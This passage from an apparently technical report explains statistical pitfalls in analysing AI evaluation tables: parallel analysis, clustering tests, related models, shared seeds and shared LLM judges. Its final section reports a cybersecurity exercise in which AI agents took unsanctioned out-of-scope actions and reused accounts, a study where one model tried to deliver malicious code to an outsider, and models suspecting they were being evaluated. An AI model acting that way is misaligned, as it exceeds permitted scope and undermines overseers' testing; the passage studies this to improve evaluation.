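The edge is a limit for large tables, so analysts usually estimate the noise level by shuffling the table they have. This method, called parallel analysis, dates from 1965. Dobriban (2017), in *Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA*, describes the widely used version:

1. Calculate the eigenvalues of the real table and sort them from largest to smallest.
2. Shuffle each column separately and calculate the eigenvalues again.
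3. Repeat the shuffle several times.
4. Keep the first component if its eigenvalue exceeds a chosen percentile of the largest shuffled eigenvalues.
5. If it does, compare the second eigenvalue with the second-largest shuffled ones, and continue until a component fails.

Dobriban uses singular values, which for standardised scores give the same ordering as eigenvalues. The algorithm in *Deterministic parallel analysis* (2017) uses 19 shuffles by default and keeps a component only if its singular value is larger than the corresponding value in every shuffle. If the behaviours were independent, the real table would have a larger first eigenvalue than all 19 shuffled tables about one time in 20, so the false-positive rate for the first component is 5%.

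Dobriban proved that in certain large tables the method keeps every factor that is clearly above the noise. The proof requires the table to have many columns relative to rows, as evaluation suites often do, and each factor to affect more than a few columns. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a factor that affects only an isolated pair of columns.

Step 2 uses a column shuffle, so the null for the first component is complete independence. This null is false whenever a general tendency makes some models show more behaviours than others. In the earlier example, half of the models are at level −1 and half at +1, and every behaviour has a slope of 1. Each pair of behaviours correlates at 0.21, which gives 37 behaviours an underlying first eigenvalue of about 8.7. With 24 models, parallel analysis would usually keep this component, even though the behaviours have no link beyond the shared level.

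The comparison with shuffled tables can also miss a real second factor when the first component is large. Suppose the first eigenvalue is 22 in a table of 37 behaviours and 24 models. The other components share the remaining 15 units of variance, and noise alone would give the largest of them an eigenvalue of about 2. But the shuffled tables have no dominant component, so their second eigenvalue is about 4, and a real second factor with an eigenvalue of 3 would fail the test. *Deterministic parallel analysis* calls this effect shadowing. An analyst can instead test for a second factor by simulating tables that contain only one factor.

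### The difficulty factor

Pass/fail results can also produce the opposite error, making a single dimension look like two. Suppose 20 models differ only in one skill. Sixteen are skilled enough for five easy tasks, and the top four of these can also do five hard ones. The easy tasks correlate at 1 with each other, as do the hard ones. An easy task and a hard task correlate at only 0.25, the largest phi coefficient possible with pass rates of 80% and 20%.

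The first two eigenvalues are 6.25 and 3.75, both above the edge of 2.9, and the other eight are zero. The second component has positive weights on the easy tasks and negative weights on the hard ones, so an analyst might report two separate skills. The table is also perfectly nested, so a fixed-totals shuffle could not change it.

Psychologists have known about this problem since 1941, when *The factorial interpretation of test difficulty* reported that differences in difficulty appear as additional factors. *Factor Pattern of Test Items and Tests* (Wherry and Gaylord, 1944) described this as a dilemma for factor analysts, because the extra factors appear even when all the questions come from the same material.

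The effect can change a conclusion. For a table of 391 questions and 24 language models, Ali calculated an edge of 25.4, but tables simulated with a single skill had a median second eigenvalue of 28.2. The real table's second eigenvalue was 29.0, which is above the edge but typical of tables simulated with a single skill.

Tetrachoric correlations don't have phi's ceiling. In the example with easy and hard tasks, they would all be estimated as 1, which would leave a single factor. But they are unreliable in small tables, where empty cells push the estimates to 1 or −1. A matrix of separately estimated correlations can also have negative eigenvalues, which no real set of scores could produce.

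The better remedy is to fit a one-dimensional item response model, simulate tables from it, and compare their second eigenvalues with that of the real table. If test items can be answered correctly by guessing, the simulation must include guessing. *Revised Parallel Analysis with non-normal ability and a guessing parameter* (2019) found that a two-parameter null, which has no guessing parameter, rejected a single dimension far too often when the data included guessing. Relatively minor skew and kurtosis (unusually heavy or light tails) in the distribution of ability barely changed the false positive rate. *On the Relevance of Assumptions Associated with Classical Factor Analytic Approaches* describes a simulation of pass/fail results with guessing in which standard parallel analysis and a visual rule both generally found too many factors.

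### One factor, several factors or discrete groups

A large eigenvalue does not show that behaviours fall into separate groups. Their loadings on a factor may vary gradually, with no gap between high and low loadings.

| Finding | Statistic | Suitable null |
|---|---|---|
| One general factor | Largest eigenvalue, with loadings of the same sign on most behaviours | Column shuffle |
| Several factors | Second and later eigenvalues | Simulated tables with one factor |
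| Discrete groups | How tightly behaviours gather within groups, compared with the distance between groups | Simulated tables with continuous factors but no groups |

If dishonest behaviours form a discrete group, an evaluator might test one or two of them to represent the rest. But if they lie along a continuum with other failures, any boundary is arbitrary, and results for a behaviour at one end may be weak evidence about behaviours at the other.

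SigClust, a method from 2008, tests whether a split into two groups is stronger than a single cloud of points would produce. Its statistic, the cluster index, is the variation within the two groups divided by the total variation. A smaller index means tighter groups. If points follow a normal distribution along a line, splitting them at the mean gives an index of 0.36, so the split appears to explain 64% of the variation even though there are no groups.

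SigClust allows for this by fitting one normal distribution to the data and simulating new datasets from it. It then clusters each simulated dataset afresh, as *Consistency of Lloyd's Algorithm Under Perturbations* (2023) describes. The p-value is the share of simulated datasets whose index is at least as small as that of the real data. *Powerful Significance Testing for Unbalanced Clusters* (2023) explains that the normal distribution may be stretched in some directions. A continuous factor therefore counts as one group. The same paper gives an example in which the conventional test could not confirm a split between a few outliers and the remaining points. An evaluator looking for three unusual behaviours among 37 could face the same difficulty.

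To apply this to an evaluation table, the analyst treats each behaviour as a point whose coordinates are its scores across the models. Pass/fail scores are not normally distributed, so tables simulated from an item response model are a more suitable null. *Algorithms for Internal Validation Clustering Measures in the Post Genomic Era* (2011) describes a general procedure that accepts any clustering algorithm and any null model.

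### Finding and testing groups in the same table

A clustering algorithm forms groups that differ, so a test that treats those groups as chosen in advance will find a difference. Suppose 20 models have normally distributed scores and an analyst splits them at the median. The two halves will typically differ by about 1.6 standard deviations, and an ordinary t-test will give a p-value of around 0.00001. The same problem arises with behaviours. In a table of 37 unrelated behaviours and 24 models, the strongest of the 666 correlations will typically be about 0.6. Testing only that pair of behaviours would give a p-value of about 0.001.

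Statisticians call this double dipping. *Inference conditional on selection* (2026) traces warnings about it to the 1940s and quotes Leo Breiman, who called it "a quiet scandal in the statistical community" in 1992. Double dipping remains common in neuroscience, genomics and ecology. For example, geneticists often sort cells into types and then test which genes differ between the types. *False Discovery Rate Control via Data Splitting for Testing-after-Clustering* (2024) warns that this produces false discoveries even when the cell types are spurious.

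Gao, Bien and Witten (2020), in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, simulated 2,000 datasets, each with 100 points and no groups. They used a standard algorithm to form three clusters in each dataset, then tested whether two of the clusters had different means. The ordinary test produced far too many small p-values.

### FailureScope

*FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) groups benchmark tasks by which language models fail them. Saban started with 18 models' results on 2,664 tasks from six benchmarks of mathematics, knowledge, coding and instruction-following, then kept the 1,253 tasks that at least one of four frontier models failed. Saban represented each task mainly by its 18 results and, to a small extent, by its wording. One algorithm compressed these representations into 30 dimensions, and another grouped them into clusters. Splitting the largest cluster brought the total to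 25.

Saban measured the quality of the clusters with the silhouette. For each task, let a be its average distance to the other tasks in its cluster and b its average distance to the tasks in the nearest other cluster:

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The average silhouette ranges from −1 to 1 and is high when clusters are compact and far apart. A repeat run produced 23 clusters with an average silhouette of 0.140. Saban then shuffled each model's results across tasks 1,000 times, kept the original cluster labels, and recalculated the silhouette each time. The shuffled values averaged −0.085, with 95% between −0.109 and −0.066, and none reached 0.140. Saban concluded that the models' separate pass rates could not explain the clusters.

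The comparison is unfair because the labels were fitted to the real table but not to the shuffled ones. Suppose 1,000 tasks have scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 on a single measure. There are no groups, but an algorithm set to find two will split the tasks at 0.5 and get a silhouette of 0.63. If the analyst shuffles the scores and keeps the labels, the silhouette falls to about zero, so the test gives p < 0.001. If the analyst instead reruns the algorithm after each shuffle, it splits the same set of scores in the same place and gets 0.63 every time, so the p-value is 1.

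Poorly fitting labels would produce the negative silhouettes in Saban's shuffled tables. With such labels, a task is no closer to its own cluster than to the average cluster, but the formula compares its own cluster with the nearest other cluster, which is usually closer. Saban kept the labels because rerunning the clustering 1,000 times would have used most of the computing budget "without changing the qualitative conclusion". But the test needs to establish whether the conclusion would change, and fewer reruns would be enough, since 99 allow a p-value as low as 0.01.

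A rerun would probably still reject independence. Saban classes 836 of the 1,253 tasks as universal failures. If this means that all four frontier models failed them, shuffling the columns would give about 524 on average, because the models' failure rates of 77%, 78%, 80% and 87% multiply to 42%. The difference could arise because some tasks are harder than others. A test for distinct kinds of failure would need a null model that includes task difficulty, with the clustering rerun on each simulated table.

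Missing data may create further structure. Twelve of the 18 models had no results on three of the benchmarks, and 55.2% of the entries in the table were missing. Saban replaced each missing entry with that model's average. Tasks from those three benchmarks therefore have identical values for the 12 models, which makes the tasks look alike regardless of which ones the models would fail. Shuffling whole columns scatters these values and destroys the similarity. An analyst could avoid this by shuffling each model's results only among the tasks it attempted. Filling the gaps with zeros instead of averages raised the silhouette from 0.119 to 0.774 and reduced the number of clusters from 25 to 10.

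Some clusters may also reflect how the results were scored. GPT-5.4 failed 96% of the questions in a business-governance cluster, while the much older and smaller Llama-2 7B failed 52%. Saban tested GPT-5.4 directly but took the Llama results from an archived leaderboard. Selecting tasks that frontier models failed explains part of this reversal, but differences in prompts or scoring could also contribute.

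Saban also clustered 363 conversations by which of five models passed them and reported a silhouette score of 0.92. Five pass/fail results allow only 32 patterns, so many conversations must have identical results. All five models failed all 162 conversations in the largest cluster. Identical points form perfectly compact clusters, so the high score is unsurprising.

The strongest evidence comes from a test in which Saban left out one model at a time, rebuilt the clusters from the others, and predicted which clusters the missing model would mostly fail. Predictions from the most similar remaining model had an average AUC of 0.88, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A majority vote of the remaining models scored 0.74. A model's failures are therefore partly predictable even when it played no role in forming the clusters. The test doesn't show that the clusters are discrete, since a similar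 model could also predict failures on groups of tasks with arbitrary boundaries.

### Valid tests for groups found in the data

The simplest remedy is to rerun the whole clustering procedure on every shuffled or simulated table. The rerun must include every choice the analyst made after looking at the data, such as the number of clusters. Saban chose two settings by comparing silhouettes, so a full rerun would repeat that comparison for each table.

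A test for groups of behaviours checks whether the table contains any groups beyond those the null would produce. *Hierarchical Clustering With Confidence* (2025) distinguishes this from testing whether two particular clusters differ. To test two particular clusters, Gao and colleagues calculate a p-value that accounts for how the clusters were chosen. It is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the clusters' true means were equal, considering only datasets in which the algorithm would find the same two clusters. Their exact calculation assumes independent, normally distributed measurements with a known variance, and pass/fail results are not normally distributed.

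Splitting the data may not prevent false positives. Gao and colleagues formed clusters from half of their points, assigned the other half to the nearest clusters, and tested that half for differences between clusters. They still got false positives, because assigning points by their values forces the groups to differ again. An evaluator who groups models and then assigns new models to those groups would have the same problem.

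Groups of behaviours avoid it if the evaluator splits the models. Sabotage and deception keep their group labels when the evaluator turns to models that had no part in forming the groups. The procedure would be:

1. Divide the models into two sets, keeping models from the same family together.
2. Find groups of behaviours using the first set.
3. In the second set, subtract the average correlation between groups from the average correlation within groups.
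4. Compare the result with the values obtained by shuffling the group labels among the behaviours.

The last step doesn't change the correlations, so a general factor that affects all behaviours equally can't produce a significant result. Ten behaviours can be divided into two groups of five in 126 ways, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.008. Six behaviours can be divided into two groups of three in only ten ways, so the p-value can't be below 0.10. Differences in base rates can create an artificial division into common and rare behaviours, which would reappear in the second set. The evaluator can check for this by shuffling labels only among behaviours with similar base rates.

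Splitting 24 models leaves about 12 in each half, and the standard error of a correlation across 12 models is about 0.30. It is often better to find the groups using all the existing models, publish those groups, and test them on models released later. This takes longer, but it also shows whether the groups still hold when training changes.

### Unstable loadings

Even when a component is real, a small table may give a poor estimate of which behaviours belong to it. For a large table containing one factor and uniform noise, a standard approximation for the similarity between the estimated and true loadings is

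similarity² = (1 − γ/(ℓ − 1)²) / (1 + γ/(ℓ − 1))

Here ℓ is the factor's underlying eigenvalue on a scale where noise has an eigenvalue of 1. A similarity of 1 means that the loadings match perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated. The formula applies when ℓ exceeds 1 + √γ, and below that the similarity is close to zero. For 37 behaviours:

| Underlying eigenvalue | Typical observed eigenvalue, 24 models | Similarity, 24 models | Similarity, 240 models |
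|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0 | 0 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 5.3 | 0.59 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 6.9 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| 9 | 10.7 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

With 24 models, the loadings of a component that only just passes the edge are therefore too inaccurate to use for naming it or deciding which tests belong together. The observed eigenvalue also overestimates the factor's strength. Adding more behaviours helps only if they reflect the same factor, because unrelated ones raise γ without raising ℓ. When two factors have similar eigenvalues, their loadings can mix, so a small change in the data may appear to produce a different pair of factors.

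A single model can strongly influence the results. When Ali removed one of 24 models from a table of multiple-choice results, the second eigenvalue fell from 49.9 to 35.0. Analysts should repeat the analysis leaving out one model at a time, then one developer's models at a time, and report how much the loadings change.

Saban resampled the 1,253 tasks 50 times and got almost the same clusters, with an average agreement of 0.99, where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means chance agreement. This shows that the clusters do not depend on a particular selection of tasks. But Saban used the same 18 models each time and left resampling them to future work, so a different set of models could still produce different clusters.

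## Related models, shared prompts and shared graders

A shuffle treats each model as independent evidence. But developers often release several versions of one model, and versions that share most of their training tend to show the same behaviours. A suite of 24 models may therefore provide only as much evidence as a far smaller number of independent models.

### When rows are interchangeable

Rows are exchangeable if swapping them would not change the probability of the table. A permutation test requires rows that are exchangeable under the null hypothesis, because the p-value is calculated as if every arrangement were equally likely.

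Suppose evaluators test five unrelated models. Two of them sabotage tasks, three deceive users, and both saboteurs are among the deceivers. There are ten ways to choose three deceivers from five models, and three of those include both saboteurs, so the p-value is 0.30. If the evaluators enter each model four times, as if the copies were separate releases, the table has 20 rows, with eight saboteurs who are all among the 12 deceivers. Fisher's exact test now gives 495/125,970, or 0.004, although the evaluators have learned nothing new. If sabotage and deception are unrelated, 30% of such tables will have complete overlap, so a test at the 0.05 threshold has a false-positive rate of 30%.

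Real relatives are rarely exact copies. For n models in families of m, the effective number of models for testing a link between behaviours A and B is approximately

n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ_A × ρ_B)

Here ρ_A is the correlation between two members of a family on behaviour A, and ρ_B is the same for B. If the members of each family are exact copies, both correlations are 1 and the formula gives 20/4 = 5. If either correlation is zero, the formula gives the full 20. A column shuffle is still valid when sabotage clusters by family, as long as deception is spread at random among the models.

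The 24 models that Petrova and Burden tested came from only nine developers. The three Claude models ranked first, second and fourth overall, and the three Mistral models ranked last. In the published overall scores, two models from the same developer correlate at about 0.78. If two behaviours each had that correlation within developers, the 24 models would provide about as much information as ten independent ones, after allowing for the different number of models per developer. A correlation between the behaviours would then have to reach about 0.63, instead of 0.40, to be significant at the 0.05 level. The suite's main dimension is still stronger than noise would explain after this correction. With ten independent models, noise alone would produce a first eigenvalue of up to about 8.5, compared with the observed 22.3.

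### Remedies and their costs

| Remedy | What it gives up |
|---|---|
| Keep one model per family | Most of the sample |
| Shuffle only within families | Any link that lies between families |
| Shuffle only within release periods | Any link that arose as models changed over time |
| Resample whole families | Reliable intervals when there are few families |
| Leave out one family at a time | A p-value, because it only shows how much one family matters |

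Keeping one model per family returns the p-value to 0.30 in the example. There are 1,728 ways to pick one model from each of the nine developers in Petrova and Burden's study, so the analyst should choose before seeing the results or repeat the test for every choice.

Shuffling within families gives a p-value of 1 in the example, because the four copies of each model are identical and no shuffle changes the table. The same happens if one developer trains all its models against both failures and another trains its models against neither. This shuffle tests whether a developer's sabotaging models are also its deceptive ones, but not whether developers that have one problem tend to have the other, which may matter more to someone choosing a supplier. It also assumes that models within a family are interchangeable, which is doubtful if the family includes both old and new releases. Shuffling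 only among models from the same family and release period addresses this, but often leaves too few models in each group to shuffle.

Resampling whole families gives a confidence interval for the correlation. The analyst draws families at random with replacement, includes every member of each family drawn, and recomputes the correlation. Wang and colleagues used this method to get their wide interval for the link between AgentHarm scores and jailbreak resistance. With five families, only 126 different resamples are possible, and the intervals tend to be too narrow.

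All of these remedies require the analyst to know which models are related. Model names help, but developers do not always disclose which model they started from. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) shows how to test for this using the models' weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The main test is itself a permutation test. A neural network's hidden units start in an arbitrary order, and ordinary training does not depend on that order, so shuffling one model's units produces an equally likely version of it. If a developer built a second model from the first, corresponding units will usually still be in the same positions, so the two models will match better before shuffling than after.

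Zhu and colleagues use two tests to check whether a pair of models is related. Among 21 models with the same architecture, the first test identified all 69 related pairs. The second works across different architectures, but its p-values are not exact. Both need access to the weights, which rules out most commercial models. Zhu and colleagues also count two models as independent if they had different random starting weights, even if developers trained them on the same data or trained one on the other's outputs. A small p-value is therefore a good reason to put two models in one family, but a large one doesn't show that their failures are unrelated.

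### Links created by seeds and prompts

The testing procedure can link the results of repeated runs of one model, even if the runs seem exchangeable. Ali had individual models answer the same questions up to 100 times, with each pass covering every question once. A model's knowledge doesn't change between passes, so it can't cause the model to get two questions right on the same passes and wrong on the same others. Any such pattern must come from something the questions share within a pass.

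| Set-up | Largest eigenvalue | Upper edge for noise |
|---|---|---|
| Separate random seed for every answer (12 sets of passes) | Below the edge in all 12 | 2.45 to 9.09 |
| One seed per pass, Qwen2.5-7B | 10.00 | 2.69 |
| One set of worked examples per pass, Qwen2.5-7B | 4.77 | 3.86 |
| One set of worked examples per pass, Llama-3-8B | 11.31 | 6.89 |

A seed fixes the random numbers the software uses to pick each word or letter. When all questions in a pass shared a seed, numbers that favoured the answer "B" favoured it on every question. The mix of answer letters varied between passes 11.8 times as much as chance predicts, compared with 1.03 times when every answer had its own seed. A pass that favoured "B" gained on questions where B was correct and lost on the others, so the number of correct answers did not vary unusually. A test based on row totals, such as the variance ratio, would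 have missed the problem.

In the prompt experiments, each pass began with five worked examples. Llama-3-8B tended to repeat the answer letters in the examples. Qwen2.5-7B did not, but its results on uncertain questions were more similar when passes shared an example.

An evaluator testing for sabotage and deception could create a similar link by using one seed or one system prompt for both tests in each run. Giving each answer its own seed and varying the prompts separately for each behaviour avoids this. If the tests must share prompts, the analyst can restrict shuffling to runs that used the same prompt.

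The 12 results below the edge don't rule out a small cluster within one model, because Ali's test could miss it. In simulations with 173 uncertain questions, the test always detected a weak link spread across all of them, with an average correlation of about 0.025. With 43 questions, it detected a link of the same strength 47% of the time. When a stronger link affected only nine questions, the test detected it in at most a quarter of simulations.

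### Answer letters

Ali's comparison of 24 models found a second dimension beyond overall skill. This dimension may reflect a preference for certain answer letters rather than a body of knowledge that some models lack. The questions were multiple-choice, and a model that favours one letter will score well on questions where that letter is correct.

To separate the two explanations, Ali moved the answer options to new letters and retested the models. If the dimension reflected knowledge, each question would keep its loading, but if it reflected letter preference, a question whose correct answer moved from B to C would take on the typical loading of questions whose answer had been C. The new loadings correlated at 0.60 to 0.64 with the letter-based predictions, but only at −0.06 to 0.16 with the questions' original loadings.

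Llama-3.2-1B was largely responsible for the excess in the second eigenvalue. It answered "A" in 81% of its replies and did worse than random guessing when the correct answer was at another letter. Removing it lowered the second eigenvalue to 35.0, which is within the range that one skill can produce. Removing any other model left the eigenvalue between 47.1 and 52.4. Some excess remained without Llama-3.2-1B in a later, smaller component.

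The letter preference barely affected average scores, because the correct answers were almost evenly divided among the four letters. An evaluator who checked only each model's accuracy would have had no reason to suspect it. Accuracy can also hide a bias in safety tests. A model that labels every transcript "unsafe" will appear skilled at detecting sabotage, deception and privacy leaks if most of the transcripts in those tests are unsafe.

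### Near-duplicate models

Ali's stricter scoring rule requires a correct answer in all four orders of the options, so a model that guesses has at most a 1 in 256 chance of succeeding, whatever its letter preference. The remaining structure was only just significant (p = 0.026 under the two-parameter null and p = 0.041 under the Rasch null).

Ali listed four groups of near-duplicates, each containing successive releases or fine-tuned versions of one model at one size. Keeping one model from each group meant removing five, and there were 24 ways to choose which to keep.

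| Models removed | p-value, two-parameter null | p-value, Rasch null |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.026 | 0.041 |
| Five near-duplicates, all 24 ways | 0.09 to 0.65 | 0.12 to 0.69 |
| Five other models, 24 random choices | 0.047 or less | 0.046 or less |
| One Phi and one Llama near-duplicate, all four ways | 0.22 to 0.69 | 0.32 to 0.38 |
| Llama-3.2-1B alone | 0.059 | 0.089 |

The third row matters because removing any five models reduces power. The result survived every time five other models were removed, so the smaller sample alone probably doesn't explain why it disappeared without the near-duplicates. But the 24 sets overlap heavily, so they amount to one comparison rather than 24 separate confirmations.

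After Ali subtracted the fitted probabilities from the models' results, the highest correlations among 276 pairs were 0.40 for Phi-3-mini and Phi-3.5-mini and 0.27 for Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Family names did not always predict these correlations. Qwen2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B had a residual correlation of only 0.03, while Mistral-7B v0.3 and Llama-3-8B, from different developers, had one of 0.19. Analysts should therefore check residual correlations as well as family names.

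Even the small excess is uncertain. Dropping the 217 questions with at least one unreadable reply raised the p-values to 0.23 and 0.12, but also left far fewer questions to test. Correcting the original p-values for the test's slightly high false-positive rate put them between 0.017 and 0.057.

Ali wrote down the main test and the list of near-duplicates before running that test, but had already seen an earlier version reject the null and had computed the correlations between pairs of models. Ali also chose the rule for accepting a null model, the focus on the two pairs and the removal of Llama-3.2-1B after seeing data, and did not correct the threshold for the number of nulls and scoring rules tried. With p-values this close to 0.05, the evidence for a second skill is weak. The evidence against one is also limited, because the test usually missed a second skill half as strong as the first.

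### One grader for several behaviours

Many evaluations use a language model as a judge. If the same judge scores several behaviours, its general impression of a model can affect all the scores. Psychologists call this a halo effect and have studied it in human raters since 1920.

Suppose that sabotage and deception are unrelated and that each has a variance of 1 across models. If the judge's impression of a model shifts both scores by the same amount, and that shift has a variance of 0.25 across models, the scores will correlate at 0.25/1.25 = 0.20. A column shuffle would detect this correlation in a large enough suite, but nothing in the table would show that it came from the judge.

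In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) had four judges compare answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. The rank correlation was above 0.93 for most pairs of criteria. Scoring each criterion separately changed the scores substantially but kept the models in the same order, so Feuer and colleagues concluded that scoring the criteria together did not cause the high correlations. The correlations could reflect an impression that persists across separate requests, or better models may give answers that are better in most respects.

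*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) analyzes the grades that twelve LLM judges gave 977 Portuguese essays on five writing skills. After the paper subtracted what essay quality and each judge's strictness would predict, the remaining correlation between skills averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49 across judges. When six of the cheaper judges graded each skill in a separate request, their median correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16.

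Human graders can have the same problem. When Sunkavalli compared AI judges with two trained human raters on the same English essays, no judge had a larger halo than the more affected human. But the size of the halo depended heavily on the null model. The same human raters had residual correlations of 0 to 0.26 when Sunkavalli fitted the model to human scores alone, and 0.36 to 0.59 when the fit included the AI judges.

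Judging several criteria together can also change individual verdicts. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compared separate and joint grading of medical conversations. One judge, Qwen3-32B, gave the same verdict under both methods on 89% of individual criteria, but matched on every criterion in only 36% of conversations. Repeated grading under the same conditions agreed at least 98% of the time, so random variation was not the main cause of the differences. The other criteria in the prompt therefore affect verdicts, but these figures don't establish whether joint grading makes verdicts on different criteria more alike. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses separate grading for its main results because of the risk of halo effects.

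A scoring format can also hide co-occurrence. If a judge must assign each failure only one of three equally common labels, any two labels will correlate at −0.5, even if the problems often occur together. In *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026), categories of reasoning error co-occurred in 50.1% of failures, but the classifier kept only one label per failure. Swapping the order of two of its checks changed the most common label for 11 of 12 models. Evaluators should let a judge assign every label that applies.

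Petrova and Burden used one judge, Claude Opus 4.5, for all 37 behaviours. Each behaviour had its own scenarios, so the judge's assessment of one conversation could not directly affect another behaviour's score. But if the judge favoured a particular writing style, models with that style would score better on every behaviour.

Human ratings of 50 scenarios correlated at 0.84 with the judge's scores, which suggests the scores are reliable overall. The judge and the human raters agreed much less on which specific problems had occurred, with an F1 score of 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. Fifty scenarios are also too few to check 37 behaviours individually, let alone the correlations between them.

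### Checking with separate graders

The most direct check is to have two judges score every behaviour, then correlate one judge's sabotage scores with the other's deception scores. Suppose each score includes judge error with a variance of 0.25:

| Source of the correlation | One judge scores both | Different judges |
|---|---|---|
| One judge's impression | 0.20 | 0 |
| Impressions that correlate at 0.4 between judges | 0.20 | 0.08 |
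| A real correlation of 0.25, with unrelated judge errors | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Psychologists call the full set of such comparisons a multitrait–multimethod matrix, which Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske introduced in 1959. *EviDial* (2026) applied it to nine symptoms of depression and five scoring protocols. Scores for the same symptom under different protocols correlated at 0.74 on average, compared with 0.31 for different symptoms under the same protocol. The protocols therefore distinguish the symptoms to some extent. To find how much of the 0.31 comes from sharing a protocol, an analyst would compare it with the correlation between different symptoms under different protocols.

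The check works only if the judges do not share the same biases. *ToolFailBench* (2026) uses judges from two developers and gives them different instructions alongside the same definitions, so that agreement is less likely to come from a single prompt. Even judges from different developers may share biases, however, and adding more of them helps less than their number suggests. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.391 between the errors of nine judges. If k is the number of judges and φ̄ is this average, the effective number of judges is

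k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ̄)

which gives 9/4.13 = 2.18. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) similarly estimated that ten judges were worth 3.51 independent ones. Some of this dependence probably comes from questions that are hard for any judge, as with models that fail the same questions. If the judges' impressions were as closely related as the errors in the nine-judge study, averaging nine judges would reduce the artificial correlation from 0.20 to 0.10. Nine independent judges would reduce it to 0.03.

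Human raters are less likely to share an AI judge's biases. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) uses human ratings as its main standard for this reason, although people rated only 300 of the 2,500 responses. An evaluator with a similar budget could have one group of people rate sabotage and another rate deception for the same models, without telling either group which model produced each response.

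Changing the judge partway through an evaluation can also make unrelated behaviours correlate. In Sunkavalli's study, replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6 lowered the average essay score by 133 points out of 1,000, or 0.74 standard deviations of the human scores. If an evaluator graded half the models before a change of this relative size and half after, two unrelated behaviours would correlate at about 0.12. Models graded by different versions of a judge are not exchangeable, so the evaluator should regrade them all with one version or shuffle only among models graded by the same version.

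## Whether failures concentrate in certain runs or kinds of task

An evaluator who runs one model many times can test whether its failures concentrate in a few runs or on certain tasks. Each row of the table is then a run or a test question instead of a model. Shared seeds and graders can still create false associations, as can differences in difficulty between tasks.

### Overdispersion

Counts are overdispersed when they vary more than they would if failures were independent and equally likely everywhere. Suppose a model attempts 20 tasks ten times each and fails 20% of the time. If every task has the same failure rate, the number of failures per task averages 2, with a variance of 10 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 1.6. If the model instead fails 40% of the time on half of the tasks and never on the others, the average is still 2, but the variance is 5.2. In general,

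variance = n × p(1 − p) + n(n − 1) × v

Here n is the number of attempts per task, p is the average failure rate, and v is the variance of the true failure rates across tasks (0.04 in the example). The second term is zero when n is 1, so an evaluator who runs each task only once can't detect overdispersion, no matter how much the true failure rates vary.

To test whether failures concentrate in certain tasks, the evaluator repeatedly shuffles the failures across all 200 attempts and recomputes the variance of the 20 task totals each time. With 20 tasks, a variance more than about 1.6 times the expected value is significant at 0.05. The uneven tasks would typically give a variance about 3 times the expected value.

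Some failures can happen several times in one run. If they are rare and occur independently of one another, the variance of the number of failures per run is about equal to its mean.

### Nineteen actions in ten runs

In AISI's cybersecurity exercise, 10 of the 122 runs contained all 19 unsanctioned actions. If each action had fallen on a run at random, the expected number of affected runs would have been

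122 × (1 − (121/122)^19) = 17.7

Ten or fewer would occur in fewer than one in ten million such placements. The variance of the number of actions per run was 1.8 to 4.8 times the mean, depending on how the actions were divided among the affected runs.

Differences between models explain only part of this concentration. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5's actions occurred in nine of its 43 runs.

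| Model | Runs | Actions | Runs with an action | Expected if actions fell at random within each model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 17 | 9 | 14.18 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 2 | 1 | 1.97 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 122 | 19 | 10 | 16.15 |

Holding each model's number of actions fixed lowers the expected number of affected runs from 17.7 to 16.1, which accounts for about a fifth of the gap between 17.7 and the observed 10. Ten or fewer affected runs would still occur in only about 3 of 100,000 random placements.

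Differences between scenarios could explain much more. AISI used two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for the agents to attack. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the permitted scope. AISI's summary does not give the number of runs on each range or the number with the faulty prompt, but the possible effect is easy to calculate. Suppose Mythos 5 would take unsanctioned actions only under certain conditions, and its 17 actions fell at random on the runs that met them:

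| Mythos 5 runs that met the conditions | Expected runs with an action | Chance of nine or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| 43 | 14.2 | 0.0004 |
| 22 | 12.0 | 0.03 |
| 15 | 10.4 | 0.24 |

If only about a third of the runs met the conditions, the actions would not be unusually concentrated. But the faulty prompt can't fully explain the out-of-scope actions, because AISI reports that agents also took them in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

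The actions were also not independent. Most were part of one agent's sustained effort, so the total of 19 depends partly on how finely AISI's staff divided that effort. Counting it as a single action would have removed much of the overdispersion. A comparison of models should therefore count affected runs instead of actions. Nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs were affected, compared with one of 79 for the other models, and Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.0003.

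Even the runs were partly linked, because AISI found that later agents reused accounts and other material that an earlier agent had left online. OpenAI (2026) confirms that GPT-5.6 Sol reused something from another developer's agent. The ten affected runs may therefore include fewer than ten independent cases of going out of scope, and the p-value of 0.0003 is probably too small.

A later experiment supports a real difference between models. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 32% for GPT-6 Astra, 8% for Opus 4.8, 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and at most 1% for the other four. All the models faced the same scenarios, so task difficulty can't explain the differences. Some of the differences might arise because several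 of the models with low rates often suspected they were in an alignment evaluation.

### Testing whether two failures share a run

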